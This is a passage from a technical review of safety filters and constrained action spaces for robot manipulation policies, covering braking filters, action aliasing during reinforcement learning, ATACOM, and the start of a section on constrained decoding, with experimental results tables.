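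Braking helps the policy only if the input it receives from a slow or stopped robot is familiar. Römer and colleagues therefore designed the policy to receive camera images and joint angles, but no speeds. A robot stopped halfway to a block then produces much the same input as one moving through that posture.

### What the conversion to joint space cost

Römer and colleagues first tested PACS in simulation, with a ball moving across the tabletop. The robot had to lift a cube, move a can or fit a square nut over a peg. The table shows the share of 100 attempts that succeeded. "Stop" means the robot had to be still whenever contact was possible, and "energy limit" means gentle contact was allowed.

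| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-space controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Joint-space trajectory, filter off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Barrier-function filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Braking, one action at a time, stop | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Braking, one action at a time, energy limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
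| PACS, stop | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, energy limit | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

PACS succeeded about 20 percentage points less often than the hand-space controller, but its safety filter caused almost none of that drop. With the filter off, the software still converted the policy's hand commands into the same joint-space trajectory as PACS but never braked for safety. Success fell from 0.91 to 0.70 in that version, and turning the filter on barely changed it.

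Römer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to small errors in the conversion, which would matter most when fitting a nut over a peg. But the first two rows also differ in timing. The hand-space controller executed eight 50-millisecond actions before the policy generated a new chunk, while the settings listed for the other methods are two 100-millisecond actions. The filter-off row is a good baseline for measuring the effect of braking, but because of this timing difference, it doesn't show how much of the earlier loss came from the change of space.

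PACS plans a trajectory from several actions in a chunk. When it planned each action separately (the rows with one action at a time), average success fell by 28 points, even though the robot still only braked along its path.

The barrier filter's result of 0.04 is strong evidence against that filter in this setting, but weak evidence about barrier filters in general. The same kind of filter reached 43% in the block-sorting task on the real arm, and AEGIS raised average task success on SafeLIBERO, where the obstacles stood still. Avoiding a moving ball can repeatedly take the arm away from its task, while avoiding a stationary bottle requires only a detour.

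### Sorting, handing over and feeding

The real-world tests covered three tasks, with 30 attempts each: sorting blocks, taking a block from a person's hand, and putting a fork with food into a mouth. The quantitative feeding tests used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration. Römer and colleagues used a diffusion policy for all three tasks and also tried SmolVLA, a small VLA, on the handover.

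| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Share of time in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Each difference in success is a single attempt, so braking did not detectably reduce success. The table counts violations, not collisions. During sorting, a violation means that the robot was still moving when the person could have reached it. In the other two tasks, it means that contact was possible and the robot had too much energy for safe contact.

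With PACS, the violation rate was zero in every task. The filter enforces the same condition that defines a violation, so this result confirms that the filter worked as designed. The result doesn't test whether the assumptions about human speed, sensor errors and harmless energy were right.

The energy limits are strict. For the handover, the limit was 0.265 joules if the person's hand could move freely and 0.014 joules if it was trapped. For feeding, the limit for the eye was 0.001 joules. If the arm's effective mass at the point of contact is 3.3 kg, as in the pendulum test of the same type of arm, these limits correspond to speeds of about 40, 9 and 2.5 cm/s.

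### When braking cannot help

PACS counts a stationary robot as safe, even if a person then falls against the arm or someone pushes a trolley into it. Preventing the impact might require moving the arm out of the way, which PACS never does. Stopping also isn't enough if the arm has already trapped someone's hand against a table, because the arm then needs to back off.

Stationary objects cause a different problem. If the planned path runs through a wine glass, the robot can stop in front of it, but waiting won't move the glass. The next chunk starts from the same posture with nearly the same camera image, so it may well lead into the glass again. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work. Getting around a stationary object requires a method that changes the path, such as CS-Pi, which was tested only in static scenes.

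### Filtering a whole chunk at once

A filter that does change the path can at least edit the steps of a chunk together. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a filter alongside a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks with 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. Among other things, the benchmark tests whether robots can avoid clutter on a table and human hands holding objects.

In the benchmark, a policy could be safe and still fail even without a filter. After training on these demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts to avoid unfamiliar hands and objects, and collided in 10.0%. Nearly 39% of attempts therefore failed without a collision. A conventional motion planner with full information about the scene succeeded in 87% and never collided. Across the benchmark, Cui and colleagues saw robots stop too cautiously, swing back and forth until time ran out, or move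 into postures from which they could barely move again, and some picked up the wrong object.

The proposed filter is for use on real robots. A barrier filter that treats each action separately can overreact to small changes, which makes the arm jitter. Cui and colleagues instead choose all the commands u₀, u₁, … in a chunk together, by minimising

Σ ‖uₖ − ûₖ‖² + λ Σ ‖uₖ − uₖ₋₁‖² + ρ Σ ξₖ

subject to hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ) hₖ − ξₖ and ξₖ ≥ 0

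The first term keeps each command close to the policy's command ûₖ. The second penalises differences between consecutive commands, which smooths the motion. In the constraint, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. If γ is 0.2, for example, h may shrink by at most 20% per step. As in WBAG, the filter may violate the constraint for a penalty, here ρ times the variable ξ, so the limit is no longer hard.

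The smoothing term applies to the commands and not just to the corrections, so the filter changes even chunks that were already safe. Suppose the policy's speeds for four steps are 10, 10, 0 and 0 cm/s, because the hand has to stop at a cup. With λ = 1 and no obstacle nearby, the filter returns about 8.6, 7.1, 2.9 and 1.4 cm/s, so the hand is still moving when it should have stopped. Penalising differences between consecutive corrections instead would avoid this, since a safe chunk needs no corrections.

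Cui and colleagues demonstrate the filter with one task on a real robot. A π0 policy had to put a blue bowl on a white plate, with a fragile bottle in the way. The robot knocked the bottle over when it ran without the filter, but went around it and completed the task when the filter was on. They write that the filter greatly reduces jitter, but they report no success rates, collision rates or smoothness measurements for it, and they don't compare it with a filter that treats each action separately.

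## What does an agent learn when a filter changes its actions during training?

Most of the policies in the last section trained without a filter, so when a filter later corrected their actions, they ended up in situations they had never seen. An obvious remedy is to train with the filter on. This can also help with what *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) calls chattering, where the motion oscillates because the controller keeps trying to cross a limit and the filter keeps stopping it. But filtering removes information from the training data, because the robot never carries out the unsafe actions its policy proposes.

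Most research on this uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many algorithms train two networks, the policy and a critic. The critic estimates q(x, u), the total future reward if the robot takes action u in state x and follows its policy from then on. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters θ to raise the critic's estimate. If the policy is deterministic (it always proposes the same action π(x) in the same state), the adjustment follows the policy gradient

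E[∇_θ π(x) · ∇_u q(x, u)]

The second factor gives the change in the action that would earn more reward, and the first gives the change in the parameters that would produce that change in the action. A stochastic policy instead samples its actions from a distribution, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected.

### Action aliasing

Suppose an action has two coordinates and the first may not exceed 1. If the policy proposes either (5, 0.4) or (1.1, 0.4), the filter sends (1, 0.4) to the motors. The robot does the same thing and earns the same reward in both cases, so the policy gets no signal that the second proposal was much closer to safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

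Aliasing is most harmful when the best action is well inside the limit. Suppose the reward is −(u₁ − 0.5)² − (u₂ − 0.9)² for the action the robot actually carries out, so the best action is (0.5, 0.9). A policy that starts at (5, 0.4) can learn to raise the second coordinate to 0.9, because this changes what the robot does. But lowering the first coordinate from 5 to 4.9 has no effect, because the filter still reduces it to 1. Training can therefore get stuck at (5, 0.9), where the robot carries out (1, 0.9) and earns −0.25, although the safe action (0.5, 0.9) would earn 0.

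Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the filter in training. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the algorithm handles it like any other unknown physics. The critic scores the proposed actions. Since all proposals that lead to the same safe action receive the same reward, a perfect critic's score doesn't change along the direction of the correction. In the example, ∂q/∂u₁ = 0 wherever u₁ is above 1.

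In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the critic scores only safe actions. At (1, 0.4) the slope of the reward is (−1, 1), which correctly points towards a smaller first coordinate. But this slope has to pass back through the filter before it reaches the policy's parameters, which means multiplying it by the filter's own Jacobian. (This matrix describes how the filter's output changes with its input, and is separate from the robot's Jacobian.) For u₁ above 1, the filter returns (1, u₂), so the matrix is

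∇_u P(u) = diag(0, 1)

The product is (0, 1), which contains no information about the first coordinate. The matrix has rank 1 instead of 2. If the second coordinate also has a maximum of 1 and the policy exceeds both maximums, the filter returns the corner (1, 1), the matrix contains only zeros, and the policy learns nothing from that example. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) calls this the zero-gradient issue and avoids it by separating the policy's updates from the projection.

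In practice, a flat critic may do less harm than a rank-deficient filter. The critic is a network fitted to limited data, so it may keep some slope where a perfect critic would have none, which may help by chance, whereas the zeros in the filter's Jacobian are exact. Random exploration also helps close to the limit. If a stochastic policy samples the first coordinate with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of its proposals fall within the limit and produce different rewards. With a mean of 5, practically none do.

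The distance measure determines which actions become aliases. For a single limit aᵀu ≤ b, the projection's Jacobian is

I − v aᵀ / (aᵀv)

where v is the direction of the correction. Multiplying this matrix by v gives zero, so a change in the proposal along v has no effect. Take the earlier two-link arm with its 0.25 m/s cap on upward hand speed. Projection in joint space turns both (1, −1) and (2, −1) rad/s into (0.5, −1). Projection in task space turns (1, −1) and (2, −2) into (0.5, −0.5). Since a limit on the hand reaches the joints through the robot's Jacobian, the lost direction can also change whenever the arm changes posture.

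### Same optimum, different route

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Either way, the policy proposes an action, the filter makes it safe and the environment responds. The proof assumes that the set of safe actions is convex, so that each proposed action has a unique nearest safe action.

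This theorem compares optimal policies, which training rarely finds when actions are continuous. A second result covers training itself, but only for some algorithms. If the policy is stochastic and the critic scores only states, as in A2C, both arrangements produce the same updates when they start from the same parameters. With a deterministic policy and a critic that scores actions, the updates differ and training can produce different policies.

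Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not lower the highest reward an agent can earn without ever breaking the limit. Their theorem requires the filter to always keep the robot in states from which it can stay safe, and to change an action only when that action would take the robot out of those states. The same filter must also stay in place after training. A joint-speed cap set for the arm's worst posture fails the second requirement because it also blocks safe commands.

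Their theorem is compatible with aliasing, since it assumes that the algorithm converges and doesn't cover how long this takes. In their tests with a simulated car, a filter that checked whether the car could still stop prevented every violation in five training runs on each of two tasks. The final reward matched or exceeded that of the same algorithm without a filter. When the car had to drive fast around a circle inside four walls, filtering also sped up learning, probably because the car spent no time on crashes.

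These filters replaced an unsafe action with a fallback manoeuvre that depended only on the car's state. All unsafe actions in a given state therefore had the same outcome, an extreme form of aliasing, but the car still learned both tasks. The algorithm used a stochastic policy, so random exploration may have made up for the missing information.

### Penalties for corrections

The usual remedy when the filter is part of the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

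w‖u − u_safe‖²

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.01 for proposing (1.1, 0.4) and 16 for proposing (5, 0.4), so the two actions no longer look the same. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the unsquared distance, which would make these penalties 0.1 and 4. The squared version penalizes large corrections much more heavily but barely penalizes small ones.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't fix the gradient, because the penalty's signal still passes back through the rank-deficient matrix. Some researchers therefore add the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. This term penalizes only the current correction, and it can pull a proposal only as far as the limit. In the example, it would move the first coordinate from 5 to 1, but not on to 0.5.

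Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the sum of all future penalties for each proposed action. An action just inside the limit may lead to a state where the filter has to intervene, so this critic can predict a lower penalty for actions further inside. Both kinds of penalty change what the policy optimises, so it may give up some reward to avoid corrections.

They tested the methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone in a vertical plane, steering a point-like robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows the average return (the sum of rewards, where closer to zero is better) for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. For methods with a penalty, it shows the best result among four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. Each method had seven training runs.

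| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With penalty in the loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, as the analysis predicts. The two remedies, a penalty in the loss and a penalty critic, removed most or all of this disadvantage. The penalty in the loss worked better on navigation, where an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best safe actions tend to lie at the limit. The penalty critic was better on the other tasks, where good actions are more often inside the limit.

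The table makes the remedies look somewhat better than they are, because it shows only the best of four weights for each one. That gave eight chances of a good result with a penalty when the filter was in the policy, and four when it was in the environment. Results also varied widely between runs. Training with the filter in the policy took roughly 3.5 to 12.5 times as long, because the computer has to differentiate the projection.

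Avoiding corrections didn't always improve performance. In the building task, a reward penalty with w = 1 reduced corrections from 17 per episode to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The pendulum policy already needed almost no corrections, and every penalty weight lowered its average return, down to −45.5 at w = 2.

When A2C was trained on the same pendulum task without a penalty, the filter corrected the policy 170 times per episode and the return was −177. A penalty with weight w = 0.5 reduced the corrections to about 0.5 per episode and raised the return to −25. But at w = 2 the return fell back to −156, and on the navigation task every weight lowered A2C's return. At w = 1, corrections on the navigation task rose from 57 to 100 per episode. The published tables give the number of corrections but not their size, so these may have been small corrections, which a squared penalty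 hardly discourages.

### Dependence on the filter

Training with a filter can produce a policy that works only with a filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. They combined filtering with a penalty on corrections, and started every attempt from a state where the filter could find a safe continuation. They then tested the policies with and without the filter. The return, which has a maximum of 250, measures how closely the drone followed its path.

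| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with w = 1 had the highest return with the filter but could barely follow the path without it. Aliasing is a plausible explanation, since a policy can rely on the filter's corrections when they are only lightly penalized. With w = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but every version of the policy, including this one, broke safety limits once the filter was off.

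Training with the filter improved the return only modestly, by about 2% over the best policy trained without it (214.1 against 210.3). In five flights of a real drone, the return was 316 with filtered training and 264 without it, but a simple penalty for breaking limits was enough to reach 312. The stronger argument for filtering is that it reduces violations during training, which matters a lot if the training takes place on real hardware. In simulation, the drone broke a limit in 0.2% of training steps with the filter and in 67 to 83% without it.

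Researchers disagree about whether the filter should stay on after training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a policy with both a barrier filter and a reward for proposing safe actions, then remove the filter. Their physical humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. They warn that a policy trained by filtering alone may never learn the limit. Removing the filter saves computation on the robot but gives up the filter's safety guarantee.

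*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead uses the same filter during training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid strategies that trigger unnecessary corrections. FAITH also trains the task policy through its filter, but the task reward has no safety term, so the policy can't accept a safety penalty in exchange for more task reward. The policy also has no direct incentive to propose safe actions, so the drone results are a reason to keep the filter on during deployment.

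### Training a flow-matching policy with its filter

Flow-matching policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations, without a reward or a critic. *ActSafeGuard* builds the shortening filter described earlier into this kind of training. Each training example goes through four steps.

1. The algorithm takes a chunk x₁ from a demonstration and random noise x₀ that already satisfies the limits, and mixes the two.
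2. The network proposes a step d from this mixture towards a finished chunk.
3. If the step would cross a limit, the filter multiplies it by a factor s so that it ends exactly on the limit.
4. The loss is the squared difference between the shortened step and the correct one, (x₁ − x₀)/N, where N is the number of generation steps.

The gradient passes back through the filter, and it takes into account that s itself depends on d. Suppose the current point is (0, 0), the first coordinate may not exceed 1, and the network proposes d = (2, 1). The filter halves the step, which then ends at (1, 0.5). For any proposal that crosses this limit, the endpoint is (1, d₂/d₁), so the filter's Jacobian at (2, 1) is

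[[0, 0], [−0.25, 0.5]]

The top row is zero because no small change in the proposal can move the endpoint across the limit. The bottom row shows that lowering d₁ or raising d₂ moves the endpoint upwards along the limit. If the demonstration steps to (0.8, 0.6), training turns the proposed step upwards until the endpoint is (1, 0.6).

Projection also gives a gradient along the limit, since diag(0, 1) keeps the second coordinate. Shortening, too, causes aliasing. The proposals (2, 1) and (4, 2) both end at (1, 0.5), so the gradient can change the step's direction but can't train the network to shorten it. This is why the endpoint's first coordinate in the example stays at 1 instead of reaching 0.8. The network can learn the right length only from examples in which the filter doesn't intervene.

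The gradient through s can matter a great deal. Blocking it but leaving the filter on during training cut success on a shoe-placing task with position and speed limits from 98% to 3%. This was far worse than training without the filter, since an ordinary policy with clipping added after training reached 90% on the same task. In a second test, a cup-placing task with position limits alone, blocking the gradient lowered success only from 97% to 95%. Both the task and the limits differed between the tests, so it is unclear which of them made the gradient so important in the first.

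### What the ActSafeGuard comparison isolates

The results given earlier for *ActSafeGuard* averaged two sets of limits. These are the average success rates under position limits alone:

| Method | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.25% | 83.25% |
| Projection, only after training | 74.75% | 76.25% |
| Clipping, only after training | 77.25% | 79.50% |
| GaugeFlow (training in transformed coordinates) | 75.00% | 77.25% |
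| Shortening, also during training | 80.25% | 82.00% |

For Fast-WAM, the paper's detailed results give 75.50% for projection and 83.00% for shortening, because of the swapped conditions mentioned earlier. Even with these figures, shortening during training avoided most of the loss that projection caused on Fast-WAM, and on π0.5 it did better than no filter.

The improvement on π0.5 is 20 more successes in 400 attempts, 13 of them in hanging up a mug. *ActSafeGuard* reports no repeated training runs, so some of the difference could come from chance in training.

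All methods started from the same pretrained weights and used the same 300 demonstrations per task and the same training settings, so differences in these don't explain the result. But of the three corrections, only shortening was also active during training. Separating the effect of the correction from the effect of training with it would require training one policy with projection and applying shortening to another only after training. GaugeFlow also includes the limits in training and did no better than clipping, so training with the limits is not enough by itself.

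The limits in this experiment also needed no translation, since they are ranges for the same joint positions that the policies output. The ranges came from the demonstrations, so they never ruled out the motions that the policies had learned to imitate, whereas a person standing in the robot's path might. The filter still changed many actions, since without it π0.5 stayed within the ranges in only 51% of steps and Fast-WAM in only 23%.

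In the corridor test on the real arm, the policy output hand positions and the limit was also on hand position, so the limit was again in the coordinates of the actions. If a policy outputs joint positions and the limit is on hand speed, the boundary depends on the arm's posture at every step of the chunk. The filter would then have to find where a straight line through joint space meets this curved boundary. The experiments don't test whether training still works in that case.

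## Can the limits be built into the action space instead?

An engineer can also choose an action space that contains no unsafe actions. This is easy for a joint's range. If a shoulder may turn between −60° and 60°, the policy can output a number between −1 and 1, which the software multiplies by 60°. Each output then gives a different legal target. GaugeFlow, one of the methods in the *ActSafeGuard* comparison, trains its policy through a more general invertible map.

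Fixed scaling doesn't work for a limit on the hand because the safe joint commands change with the arm's posture. The agent's coordinates therefore have to change with the posture too. In *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2021), Liu, Tateo and colleagues proposed ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold), which recalculates the coordinates at every control step.

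### How ATACOM works

An air hockey robot, for example, has to keep its mallet on the table top. If the agent outputs only two speeds, one along the table and one across it, it cannot lift the mallet. On a seven-joint arm, the fixed height gives one equation that the joint velocities must satisfy, so the agent outputs six numbers, one for each remaining independent way to move.

The cushion at the table's edge is harder to handle because it sets an inequality, since the mallet may be anywhere on one side of it. ATACOM turns this inequality into an equation as well. The version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, by Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), works as follows.

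1. Write each limit as k(q) ≤ 0, then as k(q) + μ = 0. The slack variable μ ≥ 0 is the remaining margin, here the distance to the cushion.
2. Treat the joint angles and the margins as one list of coordinates. The points that satisfy all the equations form a surface, the constraint manifold.
3. Find the directions tangent to this surface at the current point and make them the columns of a matrix B. Small movements along them keep the equations true.
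4. Read the agent's action a as a list of speeds along these directions, so that the command is B a.

The method also makes each margin change more slowly as it gets smaller, through a function α(μ) that is zero when μ is zero. For one cushion and a mallet whose velocity the agent controls directly, the result is

speed towards the cushion = a · α(μ) / √(1 + α(μ)²), with α(μ) = exp(βμ) − 1

Motion parallel to the cushion stays as it was. With β = 10 and distances in metres, ATACOM compares with a barrier filter that enforces dh/dt ≥ −10h like this:

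| Distance to cushion | Requested speed | With ATACOM | With the barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.5 m/s | 0.43 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 10 cm | 1 m/s | 0.86 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 1 cm | 1 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

At 1 centimetre, the barrier filter turns both requests into the same command, which is action aliasing. ATACOM keeps them different, although the difference shrinks to zero at the cushion.

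As with a barrier filter, holding a tangent velocity between updates takes the robot slightly off a curved surface. On a circle with a radius of 1 metre, a point moving at 0.5 m/s is 1.25 millimetres outside after a tenth of a second. ATACOM therefore adds two terms to the command:

B a − λJ⁺c − J⁺ψ

Here c is the error in the equations, and ψ is the rate at which that error would change without any command, for example when an obstacle moves. J⁺ converts both into the smallest command that cancels them. With λ = 10 per second, the second term pulls the point inwards at 1.25 cm/s. This removes the error over the next tenth of a second, but the next tangent step adds about as much again, so the point stays slightly outside the circle.

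Shorter steps reduce this error. In the 2021 simulations of a KUKA arm, the agent learned to hit the puck when the software updated the correction at least every 4 milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds, the correction dominated the commands and the agent learned poorly.

The choice of β involves a similar tradeoff. With β = 100, a mallet 1 centimetre from the cushion keeps 86% of its requested speed. If the requested speed is 1 m/s and the mallet holds its reduced speed for a fiftieth of a second, it moves far enough to cover 1.7 centimetres, so it hits the cushion. With β = 10, it travels only 2 millimetres. But a low β can be too cautious. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the most cautious setting never hit the obstacle but also failed to reach the target in time.

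### Learning on a real air hockey table

Liu and colleagues then let a real KUKA arm learn by trial and error under 21 limits. Fourteen kept the seven joints within their ranges, five kept the mallet within the table's edges and near its surface, and two kept the wrist and elbow clear of the table.

The policy first trained in simulation, where it scored in 87% of attempts. On the real table it scored in only 12%, because the puck and the arm moved differently than in simulation. After 3,000 more attempts on the real robot, over about 24 hours, it scored in 71%. A conventional motion planner designed for speed hit the puck harder (1.23 m/s against 0.97 m/s) but scored in 30%. Violations stayed close to zero in the evaluations, which had 100 attempts each.

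This is good evidence that a robot can learn a fast contact task on real hardware without repeatedly hitting the table. The experiment didn't test a conventional filter, so it doesn't show that safe coordinates make learning faster than correction does. Liu and colleagues did compare the two on a simulated drone, where ATACOM was safer than a barrier filter and coped better with disturbances. Its faster computation saved only about 7 minutes of a 5-hour training run. Barrier filters depend heavily on their settings, as the FAITH experiments showed, so one comparison doesn't settle which method is safer.

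ATACOM also slows movements away from a limit. In the example above, when a mallet 1 centimetre from the cushion is commanded to move away at 0.5 m/s, it moves at only 0.05 m/s, so an exploring agent tends to stay near the limit. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) fix this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their version ignores any limit that the action would move the robot away from. They report significantly faster learning in simulation and, on some tasks, better final performance.

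### What safe coordinates require

ATACOM needs a model of how the robot responds to commands and a differentiable formula for every limit, so a collision checker that only returns yes or no isn't enough.

The robot can violate its limits when ATACOM's model overstates what the robot can do. In simulated air hockey, Liu and colleagues gave ATACOM a maximum joint speed that differed from the robot's real one. When the assumed speed was too low, the robot hit the puck more slowly but mostly stayed within its limits. When it was too high, ATACOM produced commands that the motors couldn't follow. The low-level controller clipped them, and a clipped command may no longer point in a safe direction. Even with the correct speed, violations occurred in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because of the 50 Hz control rate and tracking errors.

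Limits can also conflict. A point on a table can move in two independent directions. One obstacle at its safety margin removes one of them, and several obstacles closing in from different sides can leave none. A projection then has no solution. ATACOM still returns a least-squares compromise, but this command breaks at least one limit.

Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that followed a simple hand-written policy and had to reach a target among ten moving obstacles. The table shows how often the point arrived in time without a collision, in 1,000 attempts per setting.

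| Top speed of obstacles compared with the robot | Obstacle velocities known exactly | Estimated from noisy positions | Assumed to be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| Equally fast | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 87% | 58% | 24% |

When the obstacles were as fast as the robot, collisions happened even with exact obstacle velocities, because several limits applied at once and left no safe action. Poor velocity estimates caused many more collisions. The guarantee that every action is safe therefore depends on the robot's information about its surroundings, as a filter's guarantee does.

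The changing coordinates also make learning harder, because the same action can produce different motions in different places. A standard calculation of the tangent directions may even flip one of them between two neighbouring postures, so an agent that had learned to output +1 to move left would suddenly move right. Liu and colleagues prevent most such jumps by rotating the directions to line up with the robot's original controls. But some surfaces have no smooth choice of directions. If a hand has to stay on a sphere, for example, the hairy ball theorem implies that any set of directions covering the whole sphere must jump somewhere.

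### Placing ATACOM after a pretrained policy

An agent that trains with ATACOM learns what its actions do in the safe coordinates. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) instead attached ATACOM to two policies that had trained without it. They used π0, a VLA, to control a Franka arm, and OCTO, an open-source general-purpose policy, to play air hockey with a KUKA arm.

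On the Franka arm, π0 produced joint velocities 15 times a second, and ATACOM recalculated the safe command 60 times a second. The software represented the robot as spheres and the obstacles as boxes, which it located with depth cameras after a person had marked the objects in the images.

The robot had to pick up an object and put it in a box. With ATACOM, every attempt was safe, whereas with π0 alone the robot often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. The success rate was similar on average, but with ATACOM it rose on the easiest task, apparently because the gripper no longer lost its alignment by hitting the table, and fell on the hardest, which had up to three obstacles. Successful attempts took 25 seconds on average with ATACOM and 23 without. Most of the delay came from picking up a ball about 10 centimetres from a large cardboard box, which took 30 seconds instead of 23.

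OCTO broke its limits badly in simulated air hockey, even though all its demonstrations were safe. With ATACOM added, it stayed within them and scored about as often as before.

For these policies, ATACOM is still a correction. π0 was trained on data in which the robot moved at the commanded joint velocity. If the robot carries out only a tenth of the velocity π0 outputs, the next camera image may be unlike those in the training data, as with any other run-time correction. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, an earlier, shorter version of the work, describes the method as mapping an unsafe action to a safe one.

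Tölle and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing tangent directions that preserve the original meaning of the actions as far as possible, so commands are almost unchanged far from any limit. Near a limit, ATACOM, unlike projection, also alters commands that were already safe, including those that move away from an obstacle. This may explain some of the extra time beside the cardboard box.

### Combining limits from several spaces

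A robot hand that turns an object has limits on joint angles, distances between fingers and grip quality. Wu and colleagues' method, SafePBDS, converts all of them into linear limits on joint acceleration, using a second-derivative barrier condition like the one in the earlier wall example. A quadratic program can then enforce limits from all these spaces together.

In SafePBDS, the agent's action is a push added to a default motion. One quadratic program calculates a safe default, such as reaching for a goal, and a second adds the push under the same limits. In a simulation, a single number applied to the first joint for 3.5 seconds determined which side of an obstacle the forearm passed. The agent can output any number without breaking the limits, provided the model is right and the robot follows the commanded acceleration. But the second program still corrects unsafe pushes, so different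 actions can produce the same motion (aliasing).

A Franka arm with a four-fingered hand, 23 joints in all, picked up household objects in 111 of 120 trials while controlled by SafePBDS. Wu and colleagues also used SafePBDS to rotate a bottle by more than 360° in both directions with the palm facing down, so the bottle would fall if the grip failed. While one finger moved to a new position, the limits required the other three to keep a grip that could resist a push from any direction. A search program tried up to 12 new positions for each finger that was allowed to move, simulated each one under SafePBDS and kept the sequences that worked.

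The real hand then replayed the planned joint angles without feedback. The plan worked with up to 98 grams added to the bottle, and also with 70 grams of loose weight inside it while the arm was swinging. This shows that planning under the limits produced a robust sequence of movements. SafePBDS enforced the limits live in the grasping trials, but not during the rotation.

### Joint targets, hand poses and compliance

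Choosing which quantities the policy outputs is simpler than any of these methods and comes before them. Each choice makes some limits easy to state, but others still require a conversion.

| The policy outputs | Easy to limit | Needs a conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions or velocities | Joint ranges and speeds | Hand speed, distance to obstacles |
| Hand poses or velocities | Hand speed, permitted region for the hand | Joint ranges, elbow collisions |
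| Hand targets for a compliant controller | Steady contact force | Impact force, joint ranges |

A compliant (impedance) controller makes the hand behave as if a spring connected it to its target. If the spring's stiffness is 300 N/m and the target is kept within 10 centimetres of the hand, the steady force on whatever blocks the hand is at most about 30 N. A force limit thus becomes a limit on distance, in the same coordinates as the action. This doesn't cover the first impact, which still depends on speed and effective mass. The policy can also choose the stiffness. A 2019 paper cited in *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) proposed this action space for tasks with a lot of contact.

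A policy may not perform best in the action space where a limit is easiest to state. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained policies in simulation with four action spaces and ran them on a real Franka arm. Joint velocities worked best, with 100% success at picking up a block and the smoothest motion. Policies that commanded small changes in joint position or hand pose had gentler collisions. Both kinds of command went through an impedance controller, which was probably the cause, since the collisions were gentler in both joint space and hand space.

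*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) found that policies train markedly differently with joint positions than with hand poses, even though geometry can convert each into the other. An engineer who switches from joint positions to hand poses to make a speed limit easier to write therefore needs to retest the policy's task performance.

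## What happens when a rule about whole texts is enforced one token at a time?

A language model's actions are a finite list of tokens, so leaving forbidden actions out of the action space looks easy. The usual method is constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, a program called the constrainer works out which tokens the rule allows. The software then sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero (masking) and scales up the others to sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rule forbids the first, the other two get 0.75 and 0.25.

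Developers use this when another program has to read the output. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*: one missing brace in JSON, a common data format, can make the whole output unusable.

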